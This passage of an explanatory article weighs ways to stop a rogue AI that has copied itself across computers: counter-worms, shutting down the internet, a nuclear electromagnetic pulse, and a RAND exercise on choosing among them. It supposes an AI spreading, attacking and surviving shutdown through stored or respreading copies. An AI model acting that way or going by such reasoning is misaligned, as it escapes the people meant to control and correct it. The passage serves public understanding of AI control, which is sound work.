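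The specialised AI would arguably do the least collateral damage. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes one version that Vermeer imagines, "digital vermin" that modify themselves and colonise computers. They could exploit the rogue AI's main weakness by taking up the computing power it needs. But they would also spread across other people's machines, and their makers might lose control of them too. A worm called Welchia set a discouraging precedent in 2003. It removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to patch the flaw that Blaster used, but it spread so aggressively that it clogged networks, and the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours.

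Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread and cut its copies off from one another. Vermeer considers interfering with the protocols through which separate networks exchange traffic. But the internet has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy that disconnecting it could be practically impossible, according to 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site. Egypt's government disconnected most of the country for about five days in 2011, but it had only a handful of internet providers to shut down. A global shutdown would require thousands of companies to comply. It would also do enormous economic damage and stop patches from reaching infected machines, and any copies still running could start spreading again when the connection came back.

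The nuclear option relies on the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion in space. In 1962 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and streetlights failed in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. The pulse would hit hospitals and power stations as well as infected servers. One explosion would affect only the part of the world below it, so destroying a global AI this way would take many explosions, and copies stored on disconnected disks might survive. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launch for an attack and retaliate.

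A government might have to choose among these options before it knew whether it was fighting an AI or a foreign state. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in this kind of decision. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response.
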